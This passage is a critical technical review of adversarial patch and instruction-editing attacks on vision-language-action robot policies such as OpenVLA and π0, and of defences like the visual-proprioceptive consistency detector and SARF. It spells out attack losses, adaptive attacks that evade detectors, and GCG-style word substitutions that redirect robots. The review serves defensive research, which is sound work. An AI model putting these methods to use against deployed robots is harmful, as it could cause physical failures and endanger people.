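‖change in victim‖ ≥ σ · ‖change in surrogate‖ − ε

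where σ is the smallest factor by which A stretches any direction, and ε limits how much the unexplained part can change. A large disturbance in the surrogate then guarantees one in the victim. The guarantee is only as good as σ and ε, however. If A nearly flattens even one direction, σ is close to zero and the formula promises nothing. A map that fits clean images may also fit patched ones poorly. And the account does not say which disturbances make the robot fail.

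Two other papers trace much of the weakness to the encoder. In *TAPDreamer*, Lu and colleagues optimised a patch using only a public visual encoder, and the patch disrupted world action models with different architectures. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a defence. They adversarially trained policies on some tasks, averaged the resulting changes to the encoder's weights, rescaled the average and added it to the encoder of a policy for other tasks. This raised the average success rate of a real arm facing printed patches from 20.3% to 45.8%, without adversarial training on the new tasks.

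If the same repair helps policies trained for different tasks, those policies probably share a weakness. That weakness could still concern the arm, because a repaired encoder would represent the arm better along with everything else. To decide between the explanations, someone has to intervene specifically on the arm's features.

### Phantom arms

*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Li and Xu, 2026) comes closest to such an intervention. Wang, Li and Xu first examined how several patches change the image tokens. The UADA patch mostly changes the tokens around it and gives them strongly arm-like features, which Wang, Li and Xu call a phantom robot.

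VLA-Hijack largely removed the arm-like features at the real arm, but it also changed tokens all over the image. Wang and colleagues suggest that erasing only the arm may be difficult. The loss also rewards widespread change, since it gives even the least attended token a weight of 1.

They then added an ordinary second robot arm to the image, with no adversarial pattern. OpenVLA's average success rate over the four suites fell from 68% to 4%, and π0's from 92% to 45%. This is better evidence for the arm hypothesis than the small picture in Fu and colleagues' test. The π0 result is particularly striking because π0 could in principle use its joint-angle input to tell which arm is its own. But the experiment did not test another object of the same size, so the drop might have occurred because the second arm hid part of the scene or looked unlike anything in the training data.

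### An attacker who must leave the arm alone

In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues made UADA patches for OpenVLA while penalising any change to the tokens of the real arm:

loss = loss_UADA + λ · average over arm tokens of ‖z̃ₖ − zₖ‖² / ‖zₖ‖²

With a small λ, the patch altered the arm's tokens and usually made the robot fail. As λ grew, the arm's tokens stayed closer to their clean values and the attack succeeded less often, until the patch was about as harmless as random noise. Wang and colleagues conclude that disrupting the arm's features is an important part of how the attack works.

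This goes further than an attention map, because it changes what happens to the arm's features and measures the effect on the task. But a strong penalty of any kind makes an attack harder. With a large enough λ, the optimiser improves its objective more by making a weak patch than by misleading the robot. The experiment lacks a control that penalises an equal number of background tokens, or the tokens of the target object. If patches trained with those penalties remained effective, the effect would clearly be specific to the arm.

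The result is also hard to reconcile with the phantom-robot analysis. If UADA leaves most tokens away from the patch nearly unchanged, keeping the arm's tokens unchanged should weaken the attack only slightly. The penalty also applies only to the real arm, so the patch could still create a phantom one. Perhaps small changes to the arm's tokens matter a lot, or perhaps the penalty weakens the patch for some other reason. Wang and colleagues tested the penalty only with UADA on LIBERO-Spatial, so the result may not hold for VLA-Hijack or other models.

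### Comparing the image with the joints

The experiment was part of a defence. A robot's joint sensors measure its pose independently of the camera, so a patch cannot alter their readings. Wang and colleagues' detector uses these readings to calculate where the arm should appear, then compares that with the arm's position according to the visual features.

From the joint angles, the known shape of the arm and the camera's calibration, the detector computes which image squares should contain the wrist, palm and gripper. It then scores every token k by how much better it fits typical arm features than typical background features:

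Rₖ = distance to background − distance to arm

Each distance is a squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a token lies from the average of a group and allows for the group's normal variation. Both groups come from clean training frames, 1,000 per LIBERO suite. A softmax turns the scores into weights πₖ that add up to 1. If dₖ is the distance in the image from token k to the nearest square where the arm should be, the mismatch is

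D = √( Σₖ πₖ · dₖ² )

Suppose 90% of the weight lies on the real arm and 10% on a patch eight squares away. Then D = √(0.1 × 64), or about 2.5 squares. If all the weight lies on the arm, D is zero.

When D exceeds a threshold, the defence uses feature attribution to find the patch. It computes the gradient of D with respect to the pixels, averaged over 16 noisy copies of the image, and excludes the region where the arm should be. It then blocks the highest-scoring tokens from the encoder's attention one by one until D falls below the threshold or it reaches a limit. Because the attribution explains the mismatch rather than the robot's action, it can locate the patch without a model of how the patch causes failure. Recomputing D after blocking each token shows whether blocking it helped.

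The table shows average success rates over the four suites, with 100 rollouts per suite.

| Condition | OpenVLA, no defence | OpenVLA, defended | π0, no defence | π0, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 68.0% | 68.0% | 92.0% | 91.8% |
| VLA-Hijack | 2.0% | 62.3% | 21.3% | 89.3% |
| Second robot arm | 4.0% | 60.3% | 45.3% | 83.0% |

On a real arm running OpenVLA, a UPA patch cut successes from 19 of 20 trials to 5 of 20. The defence detected the patch in all 20 attacked trials and the robot completed 16 of them.

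### Detection rates and blind spots

Wang and colleagues set the threshold using clean images with random noise patches, so the detector needs no examples of attacks. It flagged 97.8% of attacked frames on OpenVLA and 93.8% on π0, with false alarms on 1.7% and 0.9% of clean frames. At 1.7%, a 300-step rollout would have about five false alarms, but they apparently do little harm, since success without an attack hardly changed.

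Detection does not always require the joint sensors. Deep kNN, which looks only for unusual visual features, did nearly as well as the new detector on the optimised patches, and matched or slightly beat it on π0. The sensors mattered when the intruding object was an ordinary robot arm. On OpenVLA, the probability that a frame attacked this way scored higher than a clean one was 97% for the new detector and 78% for Deep kNN.

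An attacker who knows the defence can add D to the loss as a penalty to try to keep D low. Wang and colleagues tested this with UADA. With a light penalty, the patch worked but the detector caught it. With a heavy penalty, the patch escaped detection but did about as little harm as noise. This is encouraging, but as with the feature-preserving attack, a different loss might produce a patch that is both harmful and hard to detect.

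The detector may miss patches on the arm itself. It still worked well when patches were only one to three squares away, but Wang and colleagues' placement results do not cover patches that overlap the arm. Any token inside the expected region has a distance of zero, so an arm-like patch there adds nothing to D. The search for the patch also excludes this region. Tae and Lee's patch over the gripper could be one that the detector misses.

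The detector also depends on accurate camera calibration. Rotating the viewpoint by five degrees without updating the calibration raised D so reliably that Wang and colleagues propose using D to detect a camera that has been knocked out of position. An operator would then have to work out whether a patch or a moved camera had caused an alarm.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the defence may miss attacks that target objects and leave the arm's features intact. They expect such attacks to need detailed knowledge of the task and to transfer less well. Chen and colleagues' textures are a partial counterexample, since they cover the object to be handled and still transferred from π0 to π0.5. A policy has to locate that object as well as its own arm. Wang and colleagues did not test their detector on these textures.

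## Patches that draw the policy's attention to themselves

The partially observable attack by Wang and colleagues moves a model's attention away from the objects in the task, but doesn't control where it goes. Other attacks also direct it to the patch, using a loss that rewards the patch for the attention it receives. The reasoning is that a policy locates an object, such as a bowl, by attending to it, so a patch that takes this attention leaves the policy without the object's position. An optimised patch can also draw attention when its loss has no attention term, which makes it hard to tell whether the captured attention causes the policy's failure.

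### UPA-RFAS: attention from the instruction

In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu and colleagues designed UPA-RFAS, an attack meant to transfer from OpenVLA to policies whose weights the attacker doesn't have. One of the four terms in its loss concerns attention.

To compute that term, the attacker runs OpenVLA on the same frame with and without the patch. In the last two layers of the language model, the attacker takes the attention from each instruction token to the image tokens and rescales it so that each instruction token's weights add up to 1. Subtracting the clean shares from the patched ones gives the change that the patch causes. The attacker keeps only the 30% of instruction tokens that attend most to the clean image, as a proxy for the words that drive the action. For each of these, the attacker maximises

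loss_attention = d_patch − 0.8 · max(0, d_other) − max(0, 0.1 − (d_patch − d_top))

Here d_patch is the change in attention to the patch, d_other is the total change everywhere else, and d_top is the largest increase at any single square outside the patch.

The formula simplifies because the shares add up to 1 in both runs. The rest of the image loses whatever share the patch gains, so d_other always equals −d_patch, and the second term is zero whenever the patch gains attention. Suppose the patch's share for "bowl" rises from 3% to 30%, and no other square gains more than 2%. Then d_patch is 0.27, the third term is also zero, and the loss is 0.27.

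Two other terms change the image tokens, one using the sum of absolute differences and the other a contrast loss like EDPA's. The fourth, a semantic term, moves the patch's tokens towards words such as "put", "pick up" and "left" and away from the instruction. During optimisation, the attacker also adds a faint perturbation (at most 2/255) to every frame to counteract the patch's effect on the tokens. Training the patch to work despite this perturbation should make it less dependent on quirks of one model.

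The table shows average success rates on LIBERO. Each rate comes from 400 rollouts, and the patches cover 5% of the image. Lu and colleagues made one patch using simulated images and another using real-robot images, and tested both in simulation. The earlier attacks are UADA, TMA and the classifier-style attack.

| Victim | No patch | Best earlier attack, simulated images | UPA-RFAS, simulated images | Best earlier attack, real images | UPA-RFAS, real images |
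|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all suites | 98.3% | 41.3% | 5.8% | 65.0% | 40.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one version per suite | 97.0% | 60.8% | 43.5% | 84.5% | 61.5% |
| π0 | 92.0% | 88.5% | 86.0% | 89.0% | 83.5% |

The attack transfers well to OpenVLA-OFT, which descends from OpenVLA, but hardly at all to π0. π0's success rate falls from 92.0% to 86.0%, which is an attack success rate of 6.5% by Tae and Lee's formula. Their random patch reached 3.7% on π0. Lu and colleagues report no random-patch result for π0, so part of the fall may come from the patch covering some of the image. The 2.5-point lead over the best earlier attack could easily be due to chance.

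A patch evidently doesn't need to look like the robot's arm to transfer between models in OpenVLA's family. In this comparison, the UPA-RFAS patches showed no recognisable robot parts, yet they transferred better than the UADA patches, which resembled a gripper.

### Removing the attention term

Lu and colleagues removed parts of the attack one at a time, made new patches on real images and tested them on the suite-specific versions of OpenVLA-OFT.

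| Version of the attack | Success rate of the robot |
|---|---|
| Full attack | 61.5% |
| Without the attention term | 62.5% |
| Without the semantic term | 63.5% |
| Without the opposing perturbation | 62.3% |
| Without the absolute-difference term | 64.0% |
| Without the contrast term | 70.8% |
| Without either token term | 85.8% |

Without the attention term, the attack made the robot fail in four fewer rollouts out of 400, a difference of one percentage point. Chance alone could easily produce a six-point difference between two such rates. Most of the attack's effect comes from the terms that change the image tokens. With only the attention and semantic terms left, the robot still succeeded in 85.8% of rollouts, so the attack was no more effective than the earlier attacks made on real images, under which the robot succeeded in 84.5% to 90.3%.

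Another of their tests suggests that the results vary a good deal between optimisation runs. The robot succeeded in 71.3% of rollouts when the semantic term used only verbs, and in 75.0% when it used only direction words. Both patches were weaker than the one made without any semantic term. Either a poor list of words weakens the patch, or repeating the optimisation can shift the result by around ten points. If repeating it can shift the result that much, a one-point difference is even weaker evidence.

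The attention term might still matter where token changes alone are not enough. But a patch that changes the tokens strongly may also capture attention without that term. Measuring the patch's share of attention with and without the term would show whether it does.

### AGSD: attention from the action tokens

A word such as "bowl" may attend to a patch without the action depending on it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, therefore start from the tokens that produce the action. (This is not the group behind *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*.) They call their attack Attention-Guided Semantic Disruption, or AGSD. With Q for the set of action tokens and K for the image tokens inside the patch, its attention loss is

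loss_attn = −(1 / |Q||K|) Σ_{q∈Q} Σ_{k∈K} a(q, k)

where a(q, k) is the attention weight from q to k, averaged over heads in the last three attention layers that connect actions to the image. The attacker minimises

loss_AGSD = 0.8 · loss_attn − 0.2 · loss_dispersion − 0.5 · loss_misalignment

The dispersion loss is also a contrastive loss, but it compares the patched image's features with those of the clean images in the same batch, whereas EDPA compares individual tokens. The misalignment loss, much like EDPA's alignment loss, measures how much the patch changes the similarity between image and instruction, so AGSD is roughly EDPA plus an attention term.

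Zhang and colleagues gave the attention term a weight of 0.8 to make it the main driver, but that weight does not guarantee it will be. One action token's attention weights add up to at most 1. A patch covering 5% of the image spans about 13 squares, so their average weight cannot exceed 1/13. The attention term can therefore change the total loss by only about 0.06, while the misalignment term could in principle change it by up to 1. Each term's influence on the optimiser depends on the size of its gradients, which these limits do not determine.

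The table gives average failure rates over the four LIBERO suites.

| Patch | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 3.2% | 14.5% |
| Random | 49.5% | 19.7% | 19.2% |
| EDPA | 100% | 64.8% | 46.1% |
| AGSD | 100% | 97.7% | 62.6% |

The 100% on OpenVLA isn't evidence that the attention term helps, since EDPA gets the same result without one. AGSD's lead on OpenVLA-OFT and π0 is more informative, but the comparison may not be fair. The EDPA averages for those two models match, to the decimal, the ones Xu and colleagues published, so they were probably taken from that paper and not from new runs under AGSD's conditions.

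Zhang and colleagues describe the results on OpenVLA-OFT and π0 as transfer, but their example patches include some optimised for OpenVLA-OFT. AGSD also made π0 fail far more often than UPA-RFAS did (62.6% against 14.0%), although the two attacks have similar losses. This gap would be easier to explain if the AGSD patch had been optimised on π0 rather than on OpenVLA.

To see what the attention term contributes, they also tested OpenVLA with patches made using only that term and patches made using only the other two. The attention term alone raised the failure rate above that of a random patch. So did the other two terms without it, and the full loss gave the highest rate in every suite. This is better evidence for an attention term than the UPA-RFAS ablation, because here a patch with no other objective raised the failure rate.

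Still, AGSD's variant without the attention term is similar to EDPA, which made every rollout fail in the tests by Xu and colleagues. If the variant did worse, its image-level contrast loss or optimisation settings could be the cause, and improving them might have closed the gap without an attention term.

On a real PiPER arm, a printed AGSD patch cut average success over three tasks from 72.0% to 23.0%, with 100 trials per task. Stacking dropped the most, from 66% to 14%. The results do not include a success rate with a random print, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the pattern and how much from having a large printed square in the workspace.

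### A saliency map for a policy without attention weights

If a policy has no attention weights, an attacker can put another kind of attribution into the loss. *Beyond the Patch* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a policy that uses a wrist camera to steer a gripper towards a can of tomato soup. The policy is built on ResNet18, a small convolutional network, and takes no written instruction, so it is not a VLA. The attacker optimises the colours on the surface of a mustard bottle, rendering the bottle from many angles so that the pattern keeps working as the camera moves.

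Their attack does use a saliency term. It resembles Grad-CAM, a method that scores image regions by combining a network's feature maps with gradients. If A_k is the k-th feature map and a is the policy's action, then

w_k = average over positions of ∂‖a‖/∂A_k

S = max(0, Σ_k w_k A_k)

S is high where features increase the size of the movement. The attacker minimises the difference between the average saliency on the two objects:

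loss_saliency = mean of S over the soup can − mean of S over the bottle

A second loss, the pose loss, pulls the gripper towards the bottle. It has one part for the gripper's direction and one for its distance from the bottle. The saliency loss has a weight of only 0.01 in the total loss.

With both losses, the robot failed to reach the can in 81.8% of rollouts, all from starting positions where it succeeds without the attack. Without the saliency loss, it failed in 79.4%. With 2,500 rollouts per figure, chance alone would usually produce a difference of up to about 2.4 points, and variation between optimisation runs could widen it. The order of training distances mattered more. The robot failed in 81.8% of rollouts when the attacker trained on distant views first and then moved closer, compared with 75.4% when the attacker mixed all distances from the start.

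The saliency loss was surprisingly effective even without the pose loss. The robot failed in 75.6% of rollouts and went to the bottle in 73.8%. This could be because the saliency score, unlike an attention weight, contains the gradient of the action, so raising it on the bottle makes the size of the movement depend more on the bottle. A patch can raise attention weights without changing the action.

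Reducing saliency on the real target was much less effective. Lee and colleagues tried an untargeted loss that pushed the action away from the correct one and lowered the can's saliency, without drawing the robot to the bottle. Only 15.2% of rollouts failed. They explain that the bottle soon leaves the wrist camera's view and the policy then recovers. An attack that leads the robot to the bottle keeps the bottle in view.

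Shape matters for the same reason. A flat patch optimised in the same way drew the robot to itself in 39.9% of rollouts, compared with 57.9% for the bottle. The difference was largest at steep viewing angles, where a flat patch appears very narrow. Printed cubes and cylinders made a real Fetch robot miss its target in 60% to 77% of trials.

### DRIFT: attacking the first denoising step

The strongest patch against π0 has no attention term. Tae and Lee built their attack, DRIFT, around the way π0 generates actions, starting from random noise and refining it in ten steps. At step k, the network v takes the partly refined actions and the observation and predicts a direction. With o for the clean observation, õ for the patched one, and A_k and A′_k for the corresponding partly refined actions, an attack on step k maximises

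loss_k = ‖ v(A′_k, õ) − v(A_k, o) ‖²

DRIFT uses only step 0, where both runs start from the same noise z. There are no earlier steps to compute, so the attacker needs only one forward and backward pass per update.

This loss has a simple meaning. Training teaches v to predict A − z, the direction from the noise to the recorded actions. At step 0 the noise carries no information about those actions, so the best possible prediction is the average action for that observation, minus z. The noise is the same in both runs and cancels out:

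loss_0 ≈ ‖ average action given õ − average action given o ‖²

DRIFT therefore pushes the robot's average planned movement as far as possible from the correct one. Its aim is similar to UADA's, but its loss does not use finished actions.

Tae and Lee asked which of the ten steps make π0 vulnerable, attributing the vulnerability to stages of the computation rather than parts of the image. They optimised separate patches against each step. A patch aimed at any of steps 0 to 5 caused nearly every task to fail, but one aimed at step 6 or later caused almost no failures. This is probably because by the later steps the partly refined actions already show where the arm is going, so the network relies less on the image.

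One would expect an attack on several early steps to be at least as strong as an attack on the first. It was weaker:

| Steps attacked | Average attack success on π0 |
|---|---|
| First only | 99.8% |
| First three | 77.5% |
| First five | 79.7% |

The wider attacks also varied widely between runs. On LIBERO-Goal, the first-three version averaged 59.4% over three optimisation runs with a standard deviation of 27.7 points, so the ranking of the three-step and five-step versions means little.

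An attacker can use these results to choose which step to put in the loss, but they do not show that corrupting the first step is enough to make the robot fail. During a rollout, the patch stays in view for all ten steps, whichever one the attacker optimised for. In a separate test, Tae and Lee showed the network the patch at only one step and clean images at the rest. When the patch appeared at an early step, the deviation in v first shrank and then grew about threefold. This supports their view that early errors build up, but the test measured v, not the robot's success.

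### Conflicting gradients

Tae and Lee explain the weakness of wider attacks by a conflict between gradients. Let g_k be the gradient of loss_k with respect to the patch's pixels. An attack on several steps follows the sum of their gradients, and a change that helps at one step may hurt at another. The gradients for neighbouring early steps pointed in similar directions, but those for the first and last steps had a cosine of about −0.35. To measure how much the gradients cancel, they computed

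R = ‖ Σ_k g_k ‖ / Σ_k ‖ g_k ‖

which is 1 when all gradients agree and 0 when they cancel completely. R fell from 1 for a single step to 0.45 for all ten.

DRIFT's updates use only the sign of the summed gradient at each pixel, so when gradients from different steps partly cancel, the sum gets shorter but the update stays the same size. Conflict between steps does harm only at pixels where it flips the sign. If a pixel's gradient is +3 for the first step and −2 for the last, the sum is +1 and the pixel still moves the way the first step's gradient alone would move it. If the gradients are +1 and −2, the sum is −1 and the pixel moves the other way.

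Their best evidence is an intervention. Lee and colleagues combined their pose and saliency losses using PCGrad, which removes from each gradient the part that points against another gradient. The table compares attack success with a plain sum and with PCGrad.

| Steps attacked | R with plain sum | Plain sum | PCGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three | 0.94 | 92% | 100% |
| First five | 0.88 | 77% | 100% |
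| All ten | 0.45 | 14.9% | 30.9% |

Resolving gradient conflicts clearly helps with five steps. With three steps, the gradients barely conflict, and the eight-point gain is smaller than the usual variation between runs. With all ten, resolving conflicts leaves most of the lost strength unrecovered, so something else must also make that optimisation hard.

The same difficulty may explain why action-based attacks look weak on this family of models. Tae and Lee adapted UADA to change the finished actions, which requires gradients through all ten steps. It reached 13.2% on π0 and 30.5% on π0.5. The π0.5 result on LIBERO-Spatial was 34.7% with a standard deviation of 46.2 over three runs, consistent with one run breaking every task and the other two breaking 2%. The objective can evidently work, but the optimiser usually fails to find a good patch.

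DRIFT also outperformed UPA-RFAS in a comparison by Liu and colleagues, two of whom worked on UPA-RFAS. Under DRIFT, FastWAM succeeded in 40.8% of rollouts and LaWAM in 56.0%, compared with 48.8% and 81.0% under UPA-RFAS. These results show that an attacker doesn't need to target attention, but not that targeting it is a mistake, because the two attacks differ in much more than the attention term.

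### Captured attention in a failed rollout

Tae and Lee designed DRIFT without reference to attention, then checked whether its patch had drawn attention anyway. In the test mentioned earlier, attention from the word "bowl" to the patch region rose from 1.7% to between 28% and 33%. Attention in proportion to the region's area would be 3.5%. The 28% to 33% range comes from the first three steps of a failed rollout, averaged over layers and heads.

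The DRIFT patch captures much of the policy's attention. Nothing in DRIFT's loss rewards this, so it must be a side effect of changing the action. This weakens the usual argument from attention maps, that attention capture causes the failure. Zhang and colleagues show attention collapsing onto the AGSD patch throughout a rollout, and conclude that this hijacking "causally links localized visual perturbations to compounding control errors". But AGSD's loss rewards that collapse, so it would appear whether or not it caused the failure. DRIFT's map shows that attention capture can also accompany a failure when the attack doesn't target attention.

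Attention decides only how much of each token's content reaches the next layer. The output for token i is

outᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

where vⱼ is the vector that token j passes on. As an illustration, reduce these vectors to single numbers. Let the rest of the image supply 1, and suppose the policy works as long as the output stays above 0.5.

| Attention to patch | Value from patch | Output | Policy works? |
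|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 30% | −3 | −0.20 | No |
| 3% | −3 | 0.88 | Yes |
| 3% | −20 | 0.37 | No |

A patch can take a third of the attention without doing harm, and a patch that takes almost none can still cause a failure. But real networks limit how large a patch's value vectors can get, so a damaging patch will often need a good share of the attention.

The measurement also covers only one task and does not include a random patch, which might attract attention simply by being unusual. It tracks attention for the word "bowl", not for the tokens that produce the action. The robot may also fail for a more direct reason than losing track of the bowl, because it cannot pick anything up with a gripper that is already closed. In five rollouts from different tasks, the patched policy closed its gripper within the first seven control steps, long before it was near an object,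 whereas the clean policy closed it at around step 46.

The ablations also don't settle whether drawing attention to the patch causes the harm. AGSD's attention-only patch did some harm, but the pixels that raise attention to a patch also change the vectors it passes on. Separating the two effects requires intervening on the attention itself, for instance by holding the attention weights at their clean-image values while the patch stays in view.

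### Fine-tuning to keep attention in place

If captured attention does contribute to failure, keeping attention stable should protect the policy. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a defence called SARF (structure-aware robust fine-tuning). They keep a frozen copy of OpenVLA, the teacher, which sees clean images, and train a second copy, the student, to behave like it despite patches. Only the student's vision encoder changes, so the defended model runs as fast as the original. The loss is

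loss_SARF = 0.5 · loss_feature + 1.0 · loss_attention + 0.3 · loss_geometry

The feature loss keeps each of the student's image tokens pointing the same way as the teacher's. The attention loss compares how the action tokens distribute their attention over the image in the two copies, P for the teacher and P′ for the student. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, P′) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(P′ ‖ M), where M = ½(P + P′)

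KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. JS is zero when the two distributions match. The geometry loss preserves the similarities between pairs of image tokens, giving most weight to squares that the instruction attends to in the clean image.

The table shows OpenVLA's average failure rate over the four LIBERO suites. The middle column shows the rate with the defence by Xu and colleagues, which trains the encoder to produce the same tokens with and without a patch.

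| Attack | No defence | Xu and colleagues' defence | SARF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 26.8% | 23.5% |
| Random patch | 49.5% | 27.2% | 24.6% |
| UADA | 97.3% | 78.3% | 26.8% |
| UPA | 97.4% | 61.4% | 26.0% |
| EDPA | 100% | 65.8% | 27.4% |
| AGSD | 100% | 96.6% | 28.6% |

SARF raises the failure rate on clean images by only 0.3 percentage points, and with it the robot fails only a few points more often under attack than on clean images. The increase is largest on long tasks, where the failure rate is 56.8% under AGSD and 46.6% on clean images. On the real PiPER arm, SARF raised average success under the printed patch from 23.0% to 65.0%, compared with 40.7% for the other defence.

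Zhang and colleagues credit the attention loss, and their ablation on LIBERO-Spatial seems to support them.

| Training | Clean | Random patch | AGSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 14.2% | 35.8% | 100% |
| Full SARF | 14.4% | 15.0% | 17.0% |
| Without attention loss | 14.2% | 44.6% | 87.5% |
| Without feature loss | 31.6% | 34.9% | 37.2% |
| Without geometry loss | 14.0% | 21.5% | 35.8% |
| Attention loss only | 34.7% | 41.1% | 54.4% |

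Without the attention loss, most of the protection against AGSD disappears, and the model fails more often on random patches than with no defence at all (44.6% compared with 35.8%). Xu and colleagues' defence, which relies on matching image tokens, reduced the failure rate on this suite to 19.4%, so the feature loss in SARF evidently does not have the same effect. It may mainly preserve behaviour on clean images, with the attention loss providing most of the training against patches. In that case, the ablation would show that training against patches matters, but it would not show that stable attention does.

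SARF changes only the vision encoder, so it can steady the policy's attention only by repairing the image tokens. Those tokens also supply the content that the action depends on, which makes it hard to tell whether steadier attention or repaired content protects the policy. A useful control would replace the attention loss with one that matches the teacher's actions. If that protected the policy equally well, attention would be a convenient training signal but not necessarily the cause of the weakness.

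### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker with the defended model's weights can optimise a new patch against it. Testing a defence against such an attacker can considerably change how effective it appears. Tae and Lee found that JPEG compression at a medium setting cut DRIFT's attack success to 2%, but an attacker who included the compression in the optimisation raised it to 28.7%.

Zhang and colleagues did test SARF against an attacker of this kind. They optimised the AGSD patches again on the defended model, which gave a failure rate of 28.6%. However, they kept the same loss, which attacks the attention that SARF trains the encoder to protect. An attacker who knows the defence would more naturally choose another target, such as the action probabilities, which UADA attacks directly without needing to capture attention. Zhang and colleagues describe only the AGSD patches as re-optimised,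 so the failure rates under UADA, UPA and EDPA may be low partly because those patches were made for a different encoder. The real-robot test also used the same printed patch with and without the defence.

In *VLAGuard*, Yin and Zhang (2026), both from the group behind SARF, extend the AGSD attack with a penalty on abrupt colour changes, which makes the patch easier to print. Their defence keeps SARF's main ideas and also trains the attention to change consistently from one frame to the next. It aims to stop small shifts of attention from accumulating over a long task, the problem Zhang and colleagues blame for SARF's weaker results on LIBERO-Long.

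With this defence, OpenVLA's failure rate under attack fell from 100% to 25.9%, slightly below SARF's 28.6%. The gain may not come from the new term, because a patch with smoother colours may also be weaker. In 2,000 trials on a real robot, average success under attack rose from 23.0% to 67.4%. The SARF paper reports the same 23.0% success rate without a defence, so the two sets of trials may overlap.

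Yin and Zhang assume an attacker with gradient access to the policy and, where applicable, to the defence. That is the right assumption for a defence of this kind, but a strong test must also let the attacker choose the loss. A DRIFT-style or UADA-style loss that ignores attention would be a much harder test of the claim that protecting attention protects the robot.

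## Words of the instruction that change the action

The attacks so far change what the robot sees. An attacker can instead edit the written instruction and leave the image unchanged. The policy rereads the edited text every time it computes an action. Attribution can compare the influence of the whole instruction with that of the camera images, as Kim and Park do, but an attacker who wants to change as little text as possible needs a score for each word.

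### Ranking word changes by gradient

An attacker can't nudge a word the way PGD nudges a pixel, because text comes in whole tokens. But the model turns each token into a vector e before processing it, and the attacker can compute the gradient of a loss L with respect to that vector. The estimated effect of replacing token t at position i with another token w is

ΔL ≈ (e_w − e_t) · ∂L/∂eᵢ

This is a first-order attribution. It has the same form as attribution patching, with a word's vector in place of an internal activation.

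One backward pass is enough to score every single-token replacement in the instruction. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so a ten-token instruction has about 320,000 such replacements. Trying each one on OpenVLA at 0.24 seconds per action would take about 21 hours for a single image.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023 as an attack on chatbots, uses these estimates only to shortlist replacements. It then runs the model on a sample of the shortlist, keeps the replacement with the best actual loss, and repeats.

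The trial runs are needed because replacing a word is never a small step. For example, suppose a word's vector is a single number e, and the attacker wants to increase a movement F(e) = 2e − e². At the current word, e = 0 and the gradient is 2.

| e of the new word | Estimated change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | −3 |

The estimate ranks e = 3 first, but that word would reduce the movement, and the best choice is e = 1. With pixels, the limit ε keeps each change small enough for the gradient to predict its effect fairly well.

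### Forcing a chosen action

Jones, Robey and colleagues applied GCG to VLAs in 2025. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack as adding optimised text to the instruction so that OpenVLA outputs an action the attacker chose. The attacker adds the text once, before the rollout, and the text can keep producing that action for many steps as the camera image changes.

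Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reran the attack on three models in *AttackVLA*. The attack froze the robot in 79.1% of cases on OpenVLA, 6.9% on SpatialVLA and none on π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs actions as tokens.

The other two models may still be vulnerable to attacks through text despite these low rates. Li and colleagues used the settings of the original attack, which Jones and colleagues designed for OpenVLA. An attack that uses altered images instead of text froze π0-FAST in 59.8% of cases. Puthumanaillam and colleagues controlled π0-FAST through text, with a different search and goal.

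### VLA-Fool: gradients choose the word

GCG often produces gibberish, which anyone reading the instruction would notice. Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *When Alignment Fails*, introduced VLA-Fool, a collection of attacks that includes a version of GCG restricted to plausible wording. The attacker first finds the word to which the loss is most sensitive:

i* = argmaxᵢ ‖∂L/∂eᵢ‖

After using the gradient to choose which word to replace, the attacker gathers replacements with the same part of speech, runs the model with each, and keeps the one that raises the loss most. These trials are needed because a large gradient means only that some small change to the word's vector would have a strong effect, and there may be no real word in that direction.

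Yan and colleagues tested four kinds of replacement on OpenVLA, as well as a fixed suffix of code-like text, which requires no access to the model. The table gives failure rates. The averages for the last two kinds of replacement are recalculated from the results on the four suites, because the paper's printed averages don't match those results.

| Attack | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
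|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted GCG | 73.8% | 80.0% | 88.1% | 75.0% | 79.2% |
| Vague references | 50.0% | 83.3% | 88.1% | 75.0% | 74.1% |
| Changed attributes | 33.3% | 83.3% | 54.8% | 54.2% | 56.4% |
| Loosened positions or quantities | 40.5% | 43.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% | 42.6% |
| Negations and comparisons | 36.7% | 46.7% | 45.2% | 75.0% | 50.9% |
| Code-like suffix, no gradients | 69.1% | 76.7% | 100% | 83.3% | 82.3% |

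The code-like suffix did about as well as GCG, so based on these results, an attacker who only wants OpenVLA to fail has no reason to compute gradients. Gradients might still help an attacker who has to keep the wording natural, but Yan and colleagues don't report replacing a randomly chosen word for comparison, so the benefit of choosing the word by gradient is unknown.

The failure rates are also hard to interpret. Most of the percentages are consistent only with 24 to 42 rollouts per suite, so differences of 20 percentage points within a suite could be due to chance. Yan and colleagues give no failure rate for unaltered instructions. They also stopped rollouts after 200 steps, although LIBERO allows 520 on its Long suite, so some of the failures on that suite may be timeouts.

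Several of the edits also change the task. If the attacker changes "red" to "blue", a robot that goes for the blue object has followed the instruction it was given but failed the original task. A vague reference such as "the object" may leave even a person unsure what to pick up. Such failures show that OpenVLA uses the word. An adversarial edit, by contrast, would give a person no reason to act differently.

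### A misspelling that changes the destination

Puthumanaillam and colleagues set the stricter condition that the edited instruction must still read as the original command, with at most 12 characters changed and no mention of the attacker's goal. For example, a robot told to put a bowl on the stove might put it on a plate, although the instruction contains no word for a plate. The attack counts as successful only if the robot reaches the attacker's goal and fails the original task.

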